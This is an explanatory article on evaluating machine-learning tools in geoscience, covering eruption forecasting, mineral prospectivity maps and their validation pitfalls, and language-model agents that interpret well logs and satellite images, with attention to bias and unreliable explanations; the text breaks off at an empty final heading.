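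Behr, Christophersen and Miller, who are scientists at the agency, built a model for these conditions. *Probabilistic, Multi‐Sensor Eruption Forecasting* describes their Bayesian network, which uses tables of probabilities to link an eruption to tremor, earthquake rates and emissions of three gases. If one kind of evidence is missing, the network averages over the values it might have had.

A made-up example in the 2022 Bayesian-network study shows how. Suppose a crater lake is equally likely to be hot or cold, and the chance of an eruption is 20% if it is hot and 1% if it is cold. If the thermometer fails, the network gives

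0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%.

The network can still produce a less informative forecast, but someone who sees only the 10.5% cannot tell whether it was based on a measurement or produced without one.

Earth Sciences New Zealand's *New tool can forecast eruptions when volcano data goes offline* (2025) reports that, with all the data, the model showed a raised likelihood of eruption before all three explosive eruptions considered between 2013 and 2019. Without sensors on the island, it would still have given useful forecasts for two. Three eruptions are too few to establish a success rate. In August 2025, the model was running on gas data alone.

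Gas emissions can also be misleading. Scimex's *How hidden pressure builds in Whakaari volcano's underground pathways* describes a study of 14 years of emissions. The study suggests that minerals can clog the rock under the crater while gas still escapes by other routes, hiding the blockage as pressure builds towards an eruption.

### Learning from other volcanoes

Most volcanoes have too few recorded eruptions to train a forecasting model on their data alone. In *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) pooled data from 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes. They trained random forests on some of the volcanoes and tested them on others left out of the training data, an approach known as transfer learning. Their baseline used only the strength of the ground shaking and was tuned in hindsight to perform as well as possible.

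The figures are AUCs, on which a random ranking scores 0.5:

| Tested on | Trained on other volcanoes | Trained on the same volcano | Strength of shaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Bezymianny, Russia | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| All 24 volcanoes | 0.80 | – | 0.58 |

The model trained on other volcanoes did better at Whakaari than the one trained on Whakaari's own eruptions, and its score rose before the 2016 eruption that earlier versions had missed. The wider set of examples from other volcanoes may have included similar eruptions. The Whakaari-trained model scored only 0.03 higher than a baseline that used shaking strength alone, so much of what it had learned was that strong tremor signals a higher chance of eruption.

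Results elsewhere were mixed. At Ontake, the Japanese volcano where an eruption killed about 60 hikers in 2014, the model gave high scores for long stretches without an eruption. It gave no warning of the 2011 eruption of Cordón Caulle in Chile. Ardid and colleagues say it would be "premature" to call the models good enough for operational use. Transfer learning can make up for missing eruptions in the training data, but it still needs a working seismometer at the volcano, which Whakaari currently lacks.

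### What the monitoring agency uses

Published accounts do not show that the agency uses any of these models to set Whakaari's alert level. In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues found that no short-term forecast based on a peer-reviewed and validated model was operational at any New Zealand volcano. In February 2025, Ardid told RNZ that the priority was working out a rollout, and that the goal was for agencies such as GNS to use the tool (*'New generation' AI tool developed to forecast volcanic eruptions*, 2025). The agency's August 2025 announcement describes what its own tool will do "when operational". The bulletins of June, October and November 2026 list cameras, satellites and flights as the basis for the agency's assessments and mention no model, though the agency may still consult one internally.

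Under the present rules, no forecast can raise Whakaari's alert level. The agency's announcement suggests that a higher forecast might support a change from level 1 to level 2, but level 2 is currently the island's minimum, and level 3 requires an eruption. A forecast could still affect the wording of a bulletin, the timing of the next flight or the experts' survey.

The agency has gone further at Ruapehu, a volcano with ski fields on its slopes. According to *Automated Eruption Forecasting at Frequently Active Volcanoes Using Bayesian Networks*, a Bayesian network there calculates a new forecast every day and makes it available to the monitoring group. The study compares the network's forecasts for past unrest with the experts' surveys, but reports no case in which a forecast changed a decision.

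In a reconstruction of May 2016, the Ruapehu network raised its estimate of the chance of an eruption within 91 days from about 5% to 23% ten days before the experts' next survey, and its estimate also returned to normal before theirs did. The study attributes the experts' slower response partly to the survey schedule and perhaps to anchoring on the long-term rate. The network's faster response was not necessarily more accurate. Its estimate peaked at 30% in 2016 and reached 45% in 2018, but NZ Herald's *Will scientists be able to pick NZ's future eruptions?* (2022) lists Ruapehu's last eruption as September 2007. The experts, whose estimate stayed near 8% in 2018, may have been right not to react.

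If the agency adopts a model at Whakaari, it will matter when the experts see its forecast. The Auckland researchers suggest that, if the alert level is meant to describe only current activity, the group should set it before seeing the forecast and then use the forecast in the probability survey. Recording the survey answers before and after the experts see the forecast would show how much it changes their estimates and, eventually, whether it makes them more accurate.

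## Maps that rank ground for mineral exploration

Mineral prospectivity mapping scores every part of a region for its chance of holding a deposit of a particular type, so that geologists can decide where to look first. These maps are harder to check than eruption forecasts, because a mining company learns whether a map was right only where it drills, which is a tiny fraction of the ground.

### How a map gets its scores

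The software divides the region into a grid of cells and stacks layers of data on it. Typical layers are rock type, distance to the nearest fault, the strength of gravity and magnetism, and the metal content of soil or stream sediment. Known deposits serve as the positive examples. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026) distinguishes knowledge-driven maps, where geologists choose the criteria, from data-driven maps, where software learns how known deposits relate to the layers.

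An older data-driven method, weights of evidence, shows the reasoning most simply. For each feature, it compares two shares:

likelihood ratio = share of deposit cells with the feature / share of other cells with the feature.

Suppose 60% of cells with known gold deposits lie within a kilometre of a fault, compared with 15% of other cells. Being near a fault then multiplies the odds of a deposit by 60/15, or 4. If the odds start at 1 to 999, they rise to 4 to 999. A strong magnetic signal that multiplies the odds by 5 would raise them to 20 to 999, or about 2%, provided the two features are independent.

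Newer systems use random forests or neural networks, which can learn combinations of features but often hide why a cell scored highly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MineTRACE*, describe a more transparent system for eight metals in Western Australia. It draws on 9.35 million chemical samples and 3,420 known mines and deposits. Ten formulas each score a location from 0 to 1 on one kind of evidence, such as magnetism or nearby faults, and the system takes a weighted average:

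score = sum of (weight × formula's score) / sum of weights.

A formula's weight depends on how well it separates known deposits from the background. Users can click on a location to see which formulas raised its score.

### Deposits are known where people looked

A model also needs examples of barren ground, and reliable ones hardly exist. Eliasof and Haber (2026) point out in *GeoCFM* that a place without a recorded deposit may be untested, or may hold a deposit that is undiscovered or not currently worth mining. Daruna, Zadorozhnyy and colleagues (2024) say in *GFM4MPM* that developers have typically treated such places as barren anyway. For example, *Prediction and practical application of bauxite mineralization in Wuzhengdao area, Guizhou, China* describes a training set of 171 known ore sites and 171 "non-ore" sites picked at random from the study area.

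Even a correct label can go out of date, because ground that a geologist once rightly rejected could be ore today. In the early 1900s, the lowest grade of copper that companies could mine at a profit was about 4%, whereas the average economic grade in 2010 was about 0.6%, according to the National Academies' *Meeting Future U.S. Mineral Resource Needs* (2025).

The records therefore combine geology with the history of exploration:

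chance of a recorded deposit = chance of a deposit × chance that someone has found it.

Suppose a northern and a southern belt of rock each hold a deposit in 1 in 100 map cells. Because an early mine in the north made money, prospectors have thoroughly searched half of that belt but only a twentieth of the southern one. The records show deposits in 0.5% of northern cells and 0.05% of southern cells, so a model fitted to them could rate the north ten times as promising. A company that follows the map drills in the north, and any new finds there widen the recorded difference between the belts when someone retrains the model. This can happen even if every geologist involved interprets the evidence correctly.

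Landslide susceptibility maps, which score slopes by how likely they are to fail, have the same fault. Developers usually train them on inventories of past landslides. People tend to report slides that block roads or damage houses, while forest can hide a slide from aerial photographs and erosion can erase an old one. If a developer treats every slope outside the inventory as stable, the model can rate remote, forested slopes as safe. Distance to a road is especially ambiguous because cutting a road can destabilise a slope but also brings people who report landslides. A planner could then approve houses on a slope that looks safe only because nobody recorded its landslides.

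### Learning without barren examples

Positive-unlabelled learning treats cells without recorded deposits as unknown instead of barren. *Artificial Intelligence for Mineral Exploration* (Bennamoun, 2026) describes this as the natural setting for the field. The simplest version assumes that explorers had the same chance, c, of finding every deposit. If c is 0.2, dividing the model's probabilities by 0.2 corrects them without changing the ranking of cells.

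In the two-belt example, c is 0.5 in the north and 0.05 in the south, so no single correction works for both. Eliasof and Haber call mineral exploration an "extreme case" of this problem, because surveys and drilling concentrate in accessible or historically promising regions.

Daruna and colleagues, most of them at the research institute SRI, first train a network to fill in hidden parts of the map layers, which requires no deposit labels. They then measure how closely each unlabelled cell resembles the known deposits, and exclude the most similar 5–10% when they choose barren examples. This makes them less likely to label an undiscovered deposit as barren, but only if it resembles known deposits.

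GeoCFM uses no barren examples. It starts with randomly scattered points and learns to move them to where deposits occur, given the map layers. Eliasof and Haber tested it on US survey data, using map tiles that were not in the training set. The highest-scoring 5% of pixels contained 25% of the recorded deposits, compared with 13% for the best network trained on assumed barren cells and about 5% for random points. This is a clear improvement in ranking, but the test deposits, like the training deposits, were ones that people had found, so a model that had partly learned where prospectors work could also do well on them.

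Finding out whether a map's rankings reflect geology or past exploration takes new data from neglected ground. A company could spend part of its budget on low-ranked targets, but drilling a few at random would reveal little. If one low-ranked cell in 10,000 holds a deposit, 20 holes would probably all be empty whether the map was good or poor. The company would learn more by choosing low-ranked cells that a geologist favours for independent reasons, and by first checking what is cheap to observe, such as whether the rock is the type shown on the map.

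Broad surveys also help. Earth MRI, a US Geological Survey (USGS) programme, typically flies surveys along lines 300 metres apart, while a national survey in the 1970s spaced them 3 to 6 miles (5 to 10 kilometres) apart. The National Academies suggest building an atlas of mineral potential for the whole country, including areas that don't currently look promising.

### Why a random split overstates accuracy

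Neighbouring cells resemble each other because rock units, and the ore in them, often extend across several cells. Suppose a deposit covers four cells and a developer randomly puts 80% of all cells in the training set. If one of the four lands in the test set, there is a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three is in the training set. The model can then score well because the test cell resembles a neighbour it was trained on, which is a form of data leakage. Spatial cross-validation reduces this leakage by dividing the region into blocks, then repeatedly training on some blocks and testing on the others.

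In *The spatial leave-pair-out cross-validation method* (2018), Airola, Pohjankukka and colleagues measured how much standard cross-validation overstates performance on a gold-mapping task. In the worst cases, models with nearly perfect AUCs were little better than random on new data. Their stricter method withholds one deposit and one other site at a time, along with the training data near them, and checks whether the model ranks the deposit higher. Simple linear models were surprisingly competitive on this test, much as logistic regression was for aftershocks.

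Zhang and colleagues tested MineTRACE in several ways, with 30 deposits and 200 comparison sites each time. These are some of the AUCs, on which a random ranking scores 0.5:

| Metal | Deposits against random locations | Deposits against sites of other metals | Trained in the south, tested in the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.917 |
| Gold | 0.925 | 0.820 | 0.730 |
| Copper | 0.861 | 0.629 | 0.576 |
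| Manganese | 0.802 | 0.745 | 0.257 |
| Average of all eight metals | 0.919 | 0.810 | 0.684 |

Random locations make an easy test because many are in sparsely sampled areas, so a model can do well partly by distinguishing explored from unexplored ground. Comparing deposits with sites of other metals removes much of that advantage, but those sites are also harder to distinguish because their geology may be similar to that of the deposits. The fall in the last column has several possible causes: the model had no nearby deposits to learn from, the north has different geology, and the comparison sites changed between tests.

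The model did worse than random on manganese, ranking a deposit below a comparison site about three times out of four. Patterns that indicated manganese in the south seem to have indicated the opposite in the north. The paper's abstract mentions only the highest score in the last column, 0.917 for nickel.

Spatial tests can also overestimate a model's error. If the training sites are spread evenly across a map, most of the cells that need a score are close to one of them, but the test uses distant blocks, where prediction is harder. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) reproduces a simulation in which spatial cross-validation severely overestimated the error for this reason. A model that fills gaps between drill holes at a mine should be tested on nearby cells, and one meant for a new district on distant cells.

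*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that splits the data so that test points are about as far from the training data as the places where the model will be used. In its example, a map of species richness in South America, random splitting gave much better scores than this matched test. With the same settings, both approaches produce the same final map, and only its apparent accuracy differs.

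### Marking unfamiliar ground

One accuracy figure for a whole map can't show which parts of it to trust. The CAST software can also mark an "area of applicability", where the map layers resemble the training data. For each cell, it calculates

dissimilarity = distance to the most similar training example / average distance between training examples.

Distance here means the difference between values in the map layers, not kilometres. If training examples differ by 2 units on average, a cell 0.4 units from its closest training example has a dissimilarity of 0.2, and one 3 units away has 1.5. The software sets a cut-off using the dissimilarity values from cross-validation, and the tested accuracy may not apply to cells above it.

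*On the use of adversarial validation for quantifying dissimilarity* (2024) describes another approach, in which a second model is trained to distinguish the training examples from the places that need predictions. If it can do so easily, the map is being used on ground unlike the training examples.

MineTRACE has a simpler safeguard. It leaves the chemical evidence out of a score when there are fewer than three samples within 10 kilometres, and it shows how much local evidence it has. But its chat assistant didn't always report this. Five people each asked the assistant 30 questions. They rated 92% of all its answers good, but only seven of the ten about data coverage, the lowest rate for any type of question.

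Areas unlike those in the model's training data may still contain mineral deposits. A company that avoids all of them will repeat the pattern of past exploration, so some may deserve a new survey.

### How many flagged cells hold a deposit

Even a map that passes a fair test may flag mostly barren ground, because deposits are rare. Suppose one cell in 1,000 holds a deposit. The map flags 90% of the cells with deposits (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the barren cells unflagged (its specificity). In a region of 100,000 cells:

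- 100 cells hold a deposit, and the map flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 cells are barren, and the map flags 5% of them, or 4,995.

The share of flagged cells that hold a deposit is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%.

The same map would look far better on a balanced test set like the one for bauxite. With 171 ore sites and 171 barren ones, it would flag about 154 of the ore sites and 9 of the barren ones, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. An investor who took that 95% as the chance of finding ore in a flagged cell would overestimate the chance by a factor of more than 50.

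The map is still useful. It reduces the area to search by about 95% while missing only a tenth of the deposits, and a flagged cell is about 18 times as likely as an average one to hold a deposit. Geologists can use field mapping and soil samples to narrow down the 5,085 flagged cells before anyone drills. The specificity would have to rise to about 99.9% for half the flags to be correct.

### Six later gold finds

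Zhang and colleagues also checked MineTRACE against six gold finds that companies announced between 2023 and 2025. The system used public data compiled up to 2021–2022, and none of the six was among its training examples. Five of the sites scored in the top 13% of Western Australia, including one above the 98th percentile. The sixth scored near the 65th percentile.

This pseudo-prospective test is much better than checking whether the map rediscovers old mines, but comparing the discovery sites with the whole state favors the map. Because companies don't drill at random, a more useful comparison would be with sites they drilled in the same years without finding gold. If those sites scored just as high, the map would be predicting where companies drill rather than where they find gold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that six sites are too few for statistical validation and that the high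 percentiles partly reflect low scores across most of the state.

One of the six, Mustang, was about 53 kilometres from the nearest gold deposit in the database, and the local chemical evidence for gold was weak. Its score came from gravity data, rock type, nearby structures and its location in the Yilgarn Craton, an ancient block of crust. A geologist could have checked each of these before drilling. But the Yilgarn is already famous for gold, so part of the score reflects Mustang's location in a familiar region.

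### The US critical-minerals programme

The USGS assesses where the United States may have undiscovered minerals. Assessing one type of deposit in one area typically takes two years. The USGS and DARPA, the US defence research agency, started the CriticalMAAS programme to speed this up. DARPA's *CriticalMAAS* describes the aim as replacing mostly manual, occasional assessments with continuous, AI-assisted ones.

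Much of the work has gone into making old records usable. Cohen's *AI Is Powering the Search for America's Critical Minerals* describes tools for extracting data from 100,000 historical maps, most of them available only as scanned images. It also describes a database covering more than 679,000 mineral sites. These tools greatly reduce typing and tracing, but the records still come from places that people chose to explore.

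DARPA (2025) reported a dozen pilot assessments since February 2024 and said that AI tools had cut the workflow to two and a half days. One workshop reproduced national assessments of zinc, copper and nickel. This shows that the tools can reach a similar answer faster, but not that either answer is right. If both assessments rely on the same recorded deposits, they can also miss the same ground. DARPA added that AI-generated assessments would still have to meet the USGS's scientific standards and pass peer review, so a publishable assessment may take longer than two and a half days.

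In 2025, the National Academies called CriticalMAAS an early-stage initiative that "holds promise". SRI's *Can AI help us find valuable minerals?* reports that USGS geologists are now using the institute's platform for assessments. Cohen says the programme's ultimate goal is to predict undiscovered deposits. None of these accounts credits the programme with finding a new deposit.

### KoBold and the Mingomba deposit

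KoBold Metals, a US exploration company whose investors include Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos, is best known for Mingomba, a copper deposit in northern Zambia. Fortune (2024) called Mingomba a discovery and reported that KoBold's president, Josh Goldman, had compared it in size and grade with Kakula, a major copper mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The trade publication Skillings says KoBold uses AI to find what people and traditional surveys have missed for decades.

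People already knew about the copper at Mingomba when KoBold agreed to take a majority stake. Mining Technology reported at the time that the site, formerly called the Lubambe Extension Project, was claimed to be the world's highest-grade undeveloped large copper deposit. The deposit is therefore not evidence that KoBold's AI finds ore in new places.

AI may still have helped KoBold Metals work out the deposit's shape and decide where to drill, which would be valuable because deep holes are expensive. Skillings reports that the company broke ground on the $2.3 billion project in early May 2026. KoBold reports that drilling at the deposit passed 100,000 metres in July 2025, after three years. But that much drilling would improve anyone's picture of a deposit, and without a comparison nobody can tell how much the AI added.

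KoBold is also searching for lithium in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *KoBold's AI Is Reading Colonial-Era Drill Logs to Find Lithium*, the journalist Sean Whitehead (2026) describes geologists working in the bush with tablets connected to an AI system. Old drill logs may contain signs of lithium that earlier drillers had no reason to look for. But the logs cover only the places colonial-era geologists chose to drill, so a model that relies on them reflects those choices.

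Even a discovery in new ground would be weak evidence that the AI helps without a record of the failures. Suppose a company drills 50 new prospects, each with a 2% chance of success without AI. It has a 64% chance of at least one discovery. If AI doubles the chance per prospect to 4%, this rises to 87%. The company is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to have a discovery to announce with an AI that doubles its chances as with one that adds nothing.

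Five discoveries from 50 prospects would be much stronger evidence, because that result is about 13 times as likely at the 4% rate as at the 2% rate. But if the company had drilled 250 prospects and announced only the five successes, five is the number to expect without AI. The accounts of KoBold's work at Mingomba and in the Congo don't list every target its models recommended and what drilling found there, so they cannot establish a success rate.

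Companies have good reason to keep their targets secret, because rivals could claim the ground. A company could still give an outside auditor a dated, sealed list of the model's targets and those its geologists chose without the model, much as modellers submit earthquake forecasts to the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). The auditor could publish the list with all the drilling results once the company had secured or abandoned the ground.

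## Language-model agents that interpret geological data

Each tool described so far does one job, such as marking faults or scoring ground for exploration. A language-model agent can run several such tools in turn and explain the result in prose. It is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, which can answer questions and write commands for other software. A written explanation is easier to follow than a grid of fault scores, but it can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

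### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a geologist asks an agent to identify the rock types in a new well. The language model receives the request and a list of programs it can run. It replies with a command, such as one to load the gamma-ray log. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer and its reasons.

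*GeoMind* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that identifies rock types from well logs. The language model first plans which tools to use. One tool finds similar stretches of log in wells with known rock types, and another describes the curves in words. Three methods then propose a rock type: a vote among the similar stretches, a neural network and the language model itself. One program reports where the three disagree, and another flags rock sequences that were rare in the training wells. The language model then chooses the final labels. A rare sequence isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because a fault can repeat or remove layers.

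Experts can also guide an agent through written instructions. *FA-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that picks first arrivals, the moments when the first wave from a seismic source reaches each receiver. The agent loads files of experts' review criteria and worked examples, which an expert can revise without retraining the model. The developers tested it on partly artificial recordings with known answers, then ran it on 1,000 randomly chosen sets of recordings from a mountainous area. They present three of the 1,000 as examples, too few to show how often the agent succeeds.

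### GeoDecider on well logs

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDecider*, report a fuller test. Their agent labels the rock at each depth in a well:

1. A conventional classifier scores every possible rock class at every depth and picks the highest.
2. If the highest score at any depth in an interval falls below a threshold, the agent re-examines the whole interval. Otherwise the classifier's labels stand.
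3. Tools gather evidence on the interval: the classifier's scores, trends in the curves, similar readings from training wells, the labels already given to the rock just above, and notes on how each class usually appears in logs.
4. The language model, DeepSeek-R1 (2025), labels the interval three times without access to its other attempts. Its instructions stress the data in one attempt, the surrounding layers in another and geological knowledge in the third.
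5. The model compares the three versions and the evidence cited for each. It can choose a version that the other two contradict.
6. A final check looks for changes of label that the curves don't support. The model must cite evidence for any revision.

When the classifier gives an interval a wrong label with high confidence, that interval never goes beyond step 2. A wrong label can also affect the labels the agent gives to deeper rock, because it works downwards and uses its earlier labels as evidence.

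Tao and colleagues used four public datasets and kept the test wells out of training, an approach known as blind-well testing. This prevents leakage between neighbouring depths in the same well. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of depths given a label that really belong to that class) and recall (the share of a class's depths that get the right label):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

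They averaged F1 over the classes, giving common classes more weight.

| Dataset | Test wells | Classes | Depths labelled correctly | GeoDecider F1 | Best competing method F1 | GeoDecider without its tools F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 1 | 7 | 77% | 0.780 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| Facies (Kansas) | 2 | 9 | 45% | 0.448 | 0.444 | 0.431 |
| FORCE | 5 | 5 | 53% | 0.525 | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| GeoLink | 25 | 11 | 45% | 0.458 | 0.450 | 0.445 |

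GeoDecider had the highest F1 on all four datasets, but its lead was small. In the two Kansas test wells, it correctly labelled only about five more of the roughly 900 depths than the next most accurate method. Without its evidence-gathering tools, it did worse than the best competing method on every dataset. The language model was therefore useful mainly for combining evidence from other software.

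The choice of language model also mattered. With GPT-5 (2025) in place of DeepSeek-R1, F1 fell to 0.772 on SEAM and 0.433 on the Kansas wells. Gemini 3 Pro (2025) scored 0.784 and 0.448. Tao and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the system's design, not the particular model, but switching to GPT-5 put GeoDecider behind the best competing method on both datasets.

On the Kansas wells, the final check reduced the share of isolated labels, those that differ from all their neighbours, from 16.0% to 15.4%. Some isolated labels are errors, but a real bed 50 centimetres thick can also produce one, because readings are half a metre apart. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the share of isolated labels doesn't establish whether an interpretation is geologically valid.

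### GeoLog-Agent and the missing logs

In GeoLog-Agent, the language model supplies expectations about the rock instead of final labels. *Well-Log Reconstruction with Pre-trained Geological Knowledge* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the system, which reconstructs two logs often missing from old wells, density and sonic. The sonic log records how long sound takes to cross a metre of rock. Together the two logs give acoustic impedance, which interpreters need to match a well to a seismic image.

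The software divides a well into about 90 segments, averaging 20 metres. For each one, DeepSeek-V3-0324 (2025) receives the region, the depth, the name of the rock formation, statistics on that formation from eight training wells, and a summary of the six logs that do exist. It returns a probability for each of six rock types and a short reason. At each depth, the software then calculates

score of a rock type = ln(language model's probability) + ln(fit of the log readings to that rock type).

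The highest-scoring rock type guides a neural network that draws the missing curves, starting from values typical of that rock in that formation.

A language model's knowledge of a formation can help when readings are ambiguous. The Balder Formation under the North Sea contains beds of tuff, hardened volcanic ash, which is stiffer than shale but gives similar gamma-ray readings. Suppose the readings fit shale twice as well as tuff. If the model recognises the formation's name and assigns prior probabilities of 70% to tuff and 30% to shale, tuff is still more likely, because 0.7 × 1 is greater than 0.3 × 2.

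Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two blind wells. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. These are averages over both wells and both logs:

| Source of the expected rock types | R², both logs missing throughout | R², middle half missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Language model without formation names | 0.870 | 0.934 |
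| Random forest using the six logs | 0.881 | 0.944 |
| Language model with formation names | 0.906 | 0.955 |
| The true rock types | 0.916 | 0.959 |

The scores in the last column are inflated because they include the half of each well where the software kept the real measurements. On the missing half alone, the full system's average R² was 0.897. The paper's headline figure of 0.931 is also inflated because it averages the two columns.

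The formation names clearly helped, but a conventional program could also use them. For the class that combines tuff with evaporites (rocks such as salt), a random forest given the names found 33% of the depths in one well and 55% in the other, while the language model found 84% and 74%. The language model's F1 score, averaged over all six rock types, was higher than the random forest's by 9.9 percentage points in the first well but only 2.4 in the second.

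The language model may also have had information about the blind wells that the neural network lacked. The wells come from a public dataset connected with a 2020 competition, so DeepSeek's training text could have included descriptions of them, and the paper's formula for the prompt includes the well's identity. A test on unpublished wells would rule this out.

### When the expectations are wrong for the well

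Without formation names, the language model missed all the tuff in the first well. In the second well, its expectations made both reconstructed logs less accurate than using no expectations at all. Zhang and colleagues only removed information in this test, and they don't report one with false information, such as the wrong formation name.

Formation names can be wrong because a person decides where each formation begins. If that person puts the top of the Balder Formation 30 metres too deep, the language model will associate the wrong rocks with those 30 metres, and the neural network will start from the wrong typical values.

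The log readings can correct a wrong expectation only if they are distinctive enough. If the language model gives tuff a 5% chance and shale 95%, the readings must fit tuff more than 19 times as well as shale to change the result. The system also uses the readings twice, in the summary given to the language model and in the second part of the formula, so misleading readings can count against the right answer twice.

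The error would be hard to spot in the finished log because the developers trained the network to draw realistic curves. An interpreter who used the log to match the well to a seismic image would be partly treating the language model's prediction as a measurement. Developers could measure this risk without drilling by moving the formation boundaries in the test wells by 10, 20 and 50 metres and recording how much the error grows.

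Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reasoning Reliability, Prior-Evidence Contrast, and Spectral Discrimination*, tested a similar problem with satellite images. They wrote pairs of questions in which a general geological rule suggests one answer and a particular image supports another. They then calculated

prior persistence = pairs where the model repeats the general answer for the image / pairs where it got the general answer right.

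If a model gets 80 general answers right and repeats 32 of them for the images, its persistence is 40%. Wang and colleagues tested about 20 models and agents and found that geological expectations tended to override the visual evidence. Low persistence does not prove good interpretation, because a model also lowers its persistence when it gives a third answer that matches neither the rule nor the image.

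### Textbook knowledge and interpretation

Language models do very well on written questions about geology. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, Ermilov (2026) tested 72 models on 505 questions in December 2025. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from two textbooks and an online course, and Ermilov, a petrophysicist, checked samples of them against the sources.

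*Geo-Expert* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Geo-Eval, a set of 387 questions that models answer in their own words. GPT-4o grades each response from 0 to 10 by comparing it with an expert's answer.

| Model | Released | FormationEval | Geo-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 99.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 97.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 97.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 94.9% | 6.74 |
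| GPT-4o | 2024 | 92.9% | 5.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | – | 7.15 |

FormationEval can no longer measure progress among the best models, because Gemini 3 Pro made only one mistake. Some questions also contain clues to the answer. The correct option is the longest of the four in 43% of questions, compared with 25% if length were random, and options containing words such as "invariably" are always wrong. Ermilov cautions that high scores don't guarantee practical expertise.

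GeoDecider's results support this caution. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 99.6% of FormationEval's petrophysics questions, which include well logging. With Gemini 3 Pro as its language model, GeoDecider correctly labelled only 44% of depths in the Kansas wells. The two percentages measure different tasks, and some of the Kansas rock classes are hard for any method to tell apart. But a particular gamma-ray reading can be ambiguous even to someone who knows what the log measures.

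Multiple-choice questions also leave out part of an interpreter's work, because they list the possible answers. More of the geoscientists in Bond and colleagues' 2007 experiment might have recognised inversion if the researchers had offered it as one of four options. Working interpreters have to think of the possibilities themselves, and sometimes the data aren't enough to determine which is right.

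Geo-Eval's questions have no answer options, but its scores may favour Guo and colleagues' own models. They started with 2,591 questions and kept those on which their small model, trained on geology textbooks, scored within four points of DeepSeek-R1. This removed questions on which their model did much worse, so it could make that model look better. They acknowledge this possible bias. The questions also came from the same textbooks as the training data, which gives their models a further advantage over the general ones. Their best model scored 6.82, above DeepSeek-V3.2 but below GPT-5.4.

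Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the Geo-Eval and GeoDecider scores may underestimate what an agent could do now. Measuring any difference would require rerunning the tests.

### Advice on geothermal wells

*Decision-Support and Modeling with Large Language Models for Geothermal Well Arrays* (Ouko, Lujan and colleagues, August 2026) examined language models as advisers. It tested ChatGPT o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Advanced and Grok 2, all released long before the paper appeared. It also tested AskGDR, an assistant for the US Department of Energy's repository of geothermal data.

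The researchers used Google's NotebookLM to write 90 multiple-choice questions from 20 academic papers. Claude, Gemini and Grok scored at least 85% in every category. Each category had only 15 to 30 questions, so one answer could change a score by 3 to 7 percentage points. The researchers left expert review of the questions to future work. AskGDR often replied that it didn't know. This lowers its score if counted as an error, but it is more useful to a geologist than a guess.

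They also asked ChatGPT and Gemini how to design an array of 100 wells. ChatGPT estimated that experience gained during the project would cut the cost of energy from $87.90 to $44.53 per megawatt-hour, but it didn't give its assumptions or the source of its numbers. If the cost fell by 10% each time the number of wells doubled, it would be about $44 by the hundredth well. If it fell by 5%, it would be about $63. That difference could determine whether a company approves the project.

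Ouko and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct. They had better evidence on a programming task, in which they asked the models to speed up a simulation of a well by splitting the work across processors. ChatGPT o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced working code, while Gemini's version split the work into too many pieces to be efficient. The researchers could check the code by examining and running it, but they had no comparable way to check the cost estimate.

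### Invented facts and misleading explanations

Language models can state false or irrelevant things fluently. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o what happens when a wedge thickens locally. In structural geology, a wedge can be a mass of rock that builds up as plates push together. GPT-4o replied with advice on cracked concrete and carbon-fibre reinforcement, and scored 0. The question's wording was partly at fault because it didn't mention rock. A geologist would notice this mistake immediately, but might miss an invented density or a misattributed well.

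Citations help only if someone checks them. AskGDR often cited related sources even when its answers were wrong. GeoDecider gives every piece of evidence an identifier, so a simple program could confirm that a cited record exists, but a person would still have to judge whether it supports the conclusion.

A model can also give a correct answer with a faulty explanation. Wang and colleagues showed Qwen-3.8 Max a satellite image of an area that was mostly granite, and it identified the granite correctly. But its explanation misidentified a river as the Yarlung Tsangpo in Tibet and treated dark patches as evidence of granite, though neither the image nor the geological data supported this. A geologist who trusted that explanation might look for granite in dark patches elsewhere.

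To detect this kind of problem, Wang and colleagues score five stages of an interpretation, from describing the image to distinguishing similar rocks. They then replace each stage's score with the lowest score so far, so that a good final answer can't make up for a poor early step. If a model scores 90, 40, 80, 95 and 100, its ordinary average is 81. Under their rule the scores become 90, 40, 40, 40 and 40, which average 50.

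Even an accurate explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the reasons that produced the answer. Suppose GeoDecider labels an interval as sandstone and cites a drop in the gamma-ray curve. A developer could remove the drop from the evidence and rerun the agent several times. If the label never changed, the drop probably didn't decide it. Tao and colleagues' tests without particular tools show that the evidence improves the labels on average, but not that each cited item influenced its label.

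### Agreement with the user and missing data

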